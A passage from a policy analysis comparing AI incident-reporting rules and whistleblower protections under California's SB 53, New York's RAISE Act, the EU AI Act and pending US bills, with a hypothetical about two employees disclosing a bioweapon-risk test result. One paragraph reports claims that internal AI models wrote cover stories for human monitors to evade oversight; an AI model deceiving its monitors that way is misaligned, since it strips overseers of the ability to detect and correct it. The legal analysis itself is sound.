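| California's SB 53 | Only after death, injury or catastrophic damage | Office of Emergency Services within 15 days | To the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people in the company |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Only after death, injury or catastrophic damage | An office in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours | None of its own |
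| EU AI Act and code of practice | Yes for developers that signed the code, even if nobody is hurt | EU AI Office within five days | To the company and authorities, and to the public under some conditions |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | No | Not applicable | To the government and within the company |

SB 53 covers models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers to report a "critical safety incident". Theft of weights counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury" or, possibly, if poor storage of the model contributed to a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage (excluding any fall in the company's share price), from certain kinds of incident.

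Suppose an intelligence service copies a model in March and the developer discovers the theft in April. Nobody has been hurt, so SB 53 doesn't require a report. In October the service uses the model to attack a hospital, and a patient dies. The theft is now reportable, but the developer may never find out that its model was involved. If the service instead used the model only for spying, the theft might never become reportable.

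The law therefore does not cover the kind of theft that would probably be most valuable to a state. It probably would not have covered the Medicare break-in either, which OpenAI took a month to report to Australia, because that also caused no known injury.

One argument for a threshold is that the law's definition includes unauthorized access to weights as well as copying. Without the injury condition, a developer might have to report an employee who kept an old login a day too long, and an office that received hundreds of such reports could overlook the important one. But the legislature could have solved this by requiring a report whenever a developer confirms that someone has copied the weights.

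Under SB 53, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring, even if no one is injured, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If the Axios sources were right that internal models had written cover stories for human monitors, some of those cases might qualify. A developer could therefore have to report a model's attempt to escape its controls, but not a spy's theft of the same model if the theft injured no one.

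When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, a developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The public may hear little about any of these reports because they are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymized totals once a year, starting in 2027.

CIO Dive reports that New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text published by the New York State Senate has the same injury condition and 24-hour emergency rule as California's law. Its 72-hour deadline is stricter and starts as soon as the developer has good reason to believe an incident has happened. A company that waited for a complete investigation, as OpenAI did with Medicare, would miss that deadline.

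The penalties are small for the largest developers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendments cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. For a company as highly valued as OpenAI, bad publicity would probably be a bigger concern than the fine.

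The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. It defines these incidents by their consequences, such as a death or serious damage to property. But the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025 to help developers comply, explicitly lists the exfiltration of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach. Developers that signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, should send a first report within five days of learning of such a breach. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign.

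An American developer could therefore have to tell officials in Brussels about a theft that it didn't have to report in Sacramento. Congress could change this. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the proposed FRONTIER Act would require developers to report safety incidents and submit to independent reviews. It would also replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. If the Act copied those laws' definition of an incident, developers still wouldn't have to report most thefts, so a shorter deadline would make little difference.

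### The export rule on closed weights

For a few months, the US government planned to require a license to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to many countries. The Commerce Department issued the rule in January 2025, using the same threshold as SB 53, 10^26 training operations. The rule exempted open-weight models and, for many transfers, companies from the US and close allies.

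Companies would have had to start complying on 15 May 2025. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it, arguing that the rule would stifle innovation and burden companies.

The rule would have done little to stop theft directly, because it relied on export licenses, which spies would not seek. It could have affected where companies stored their weights, and a developer that moved a model to a data center abroad would have had to consider who could access it there. But the rule contained no general requirement to report thefts to the government, so its withdrawal did not create the gap in reporting.

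### Whom an employee may tell

SB 53's strongest protections are for "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for disclosing information to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or a covered colleague who can investigate the problem. The protection applies if they have reasonable cause to believe the information reveals a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's safety rules.

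Those rules help people who worry about stolen weights. Large developers must publish how they protect unreleased weights and follow what they published. A security engineer who finds that the company has ignored its published protections can therefore report it to the attorney general before anyone steals the weights, even though the company wouldn't have to report a theft.

Critics object that the law protects too few people. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* makes a similar complaint, but says the law protects covered employees who warn the public. In fact, the law doesn't list the public or the press among the recipients of protected reports. Employees who don't qualify can still use California's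 general whistleblower law to report violations, but they have less protection when they report a danger that breaks no rule.

Outside evaluators aren't on the list either, so SB 53's whistleblower section doesn't protect an OpenAI employee who gives METR a confidential document without permission, even if METR could understand it better than anyone in the attorney general's office.

New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees there have to rely on the state's general labor law, which covers reports to supervisors and public bodies.

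The pending federal bill would protect more people, including former employees and independent contractors. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would cover reports of dangers to public safety and of security weaknesses that could let a foreign entity acquire AI technology. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November. As introduced, it would protect disclosures to federal officials, Congress and managers, but not to newspapers.

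### Two employees with the same test report

In a hypothetical case, Ruth and Owen test models for a large developer in California. They have a report showing that an unreleased model gave expert-level help with a biological weapon in 12 of 200 runs, with all its safeguards on. The company plans to release the model next week, and the draft system card doesn't mention the result. Ruth takes the report to the attorney general, and Owen gives it to a newspaper.

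Ruth has good protection. Her job makes her a covered employee, and she has reasonable cause to believe that the release would be dangerous. If the company fires her, she has to show that her disclosure probably contributed to the decision. The company then has to prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway for a legitimate reason. The company would find it hard to meet that standard by vaguely citing a breach of trust.

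Small changes in the facts would weaken Ruth's position. If she worked in sales and had found the report in a shared folder, she would probably not be a covered employee. Her position would also be weaker if she sent the report to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports but is not on SB 53's list of protected recipients. The general whistleblower law might still protect her, but only if she reasonably believed that the company was breaking the law, and an unpublished draft system card may not be a violation yet.

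SB 53 does not protect Owen for going to the newspaper, whether he gave the reporter only the result or also the prompts that a criminal would need. The company could fire him and probably sue him for breaking his confidentiality agreement, even if the report is accurate and the article persuades the company to delay the release.

Owen would have a better chance in the EU. Since August 2026, its whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act. They can protect someone who goes public after the authorities have failed to act, usually within three months, or who reasonably believes there is an imminent danger to the public. With a release planned for next week, he could argue he had no time to wait. He would still have to connect the danger to a breach of EU law.

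Ruth's choice is safer for the public in one way, because an investigator can read the whole report without publishing the prompts. But the attorney general may not have anyone who can assess it within a week. SB 53 provides for fines but doesn't let the state block a release. Her report is also exempt from the public records law, so if the company releases the model anyway, its customers may never learn about the 12 runs.

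California could keep Ruth's route as the normal one but also protect Owen in limited circumstances, much as the "right to warn" signatories proposed. An employee could go to the press if the authorities had failed to act or the danger was too urgent to wait, provided he withheld details that would help an attacker. Companies would object that employees will sometimes misjudge the danger. They will, but a court could examine whether Owen's belief was reasonable, as it already would for Ruth's.
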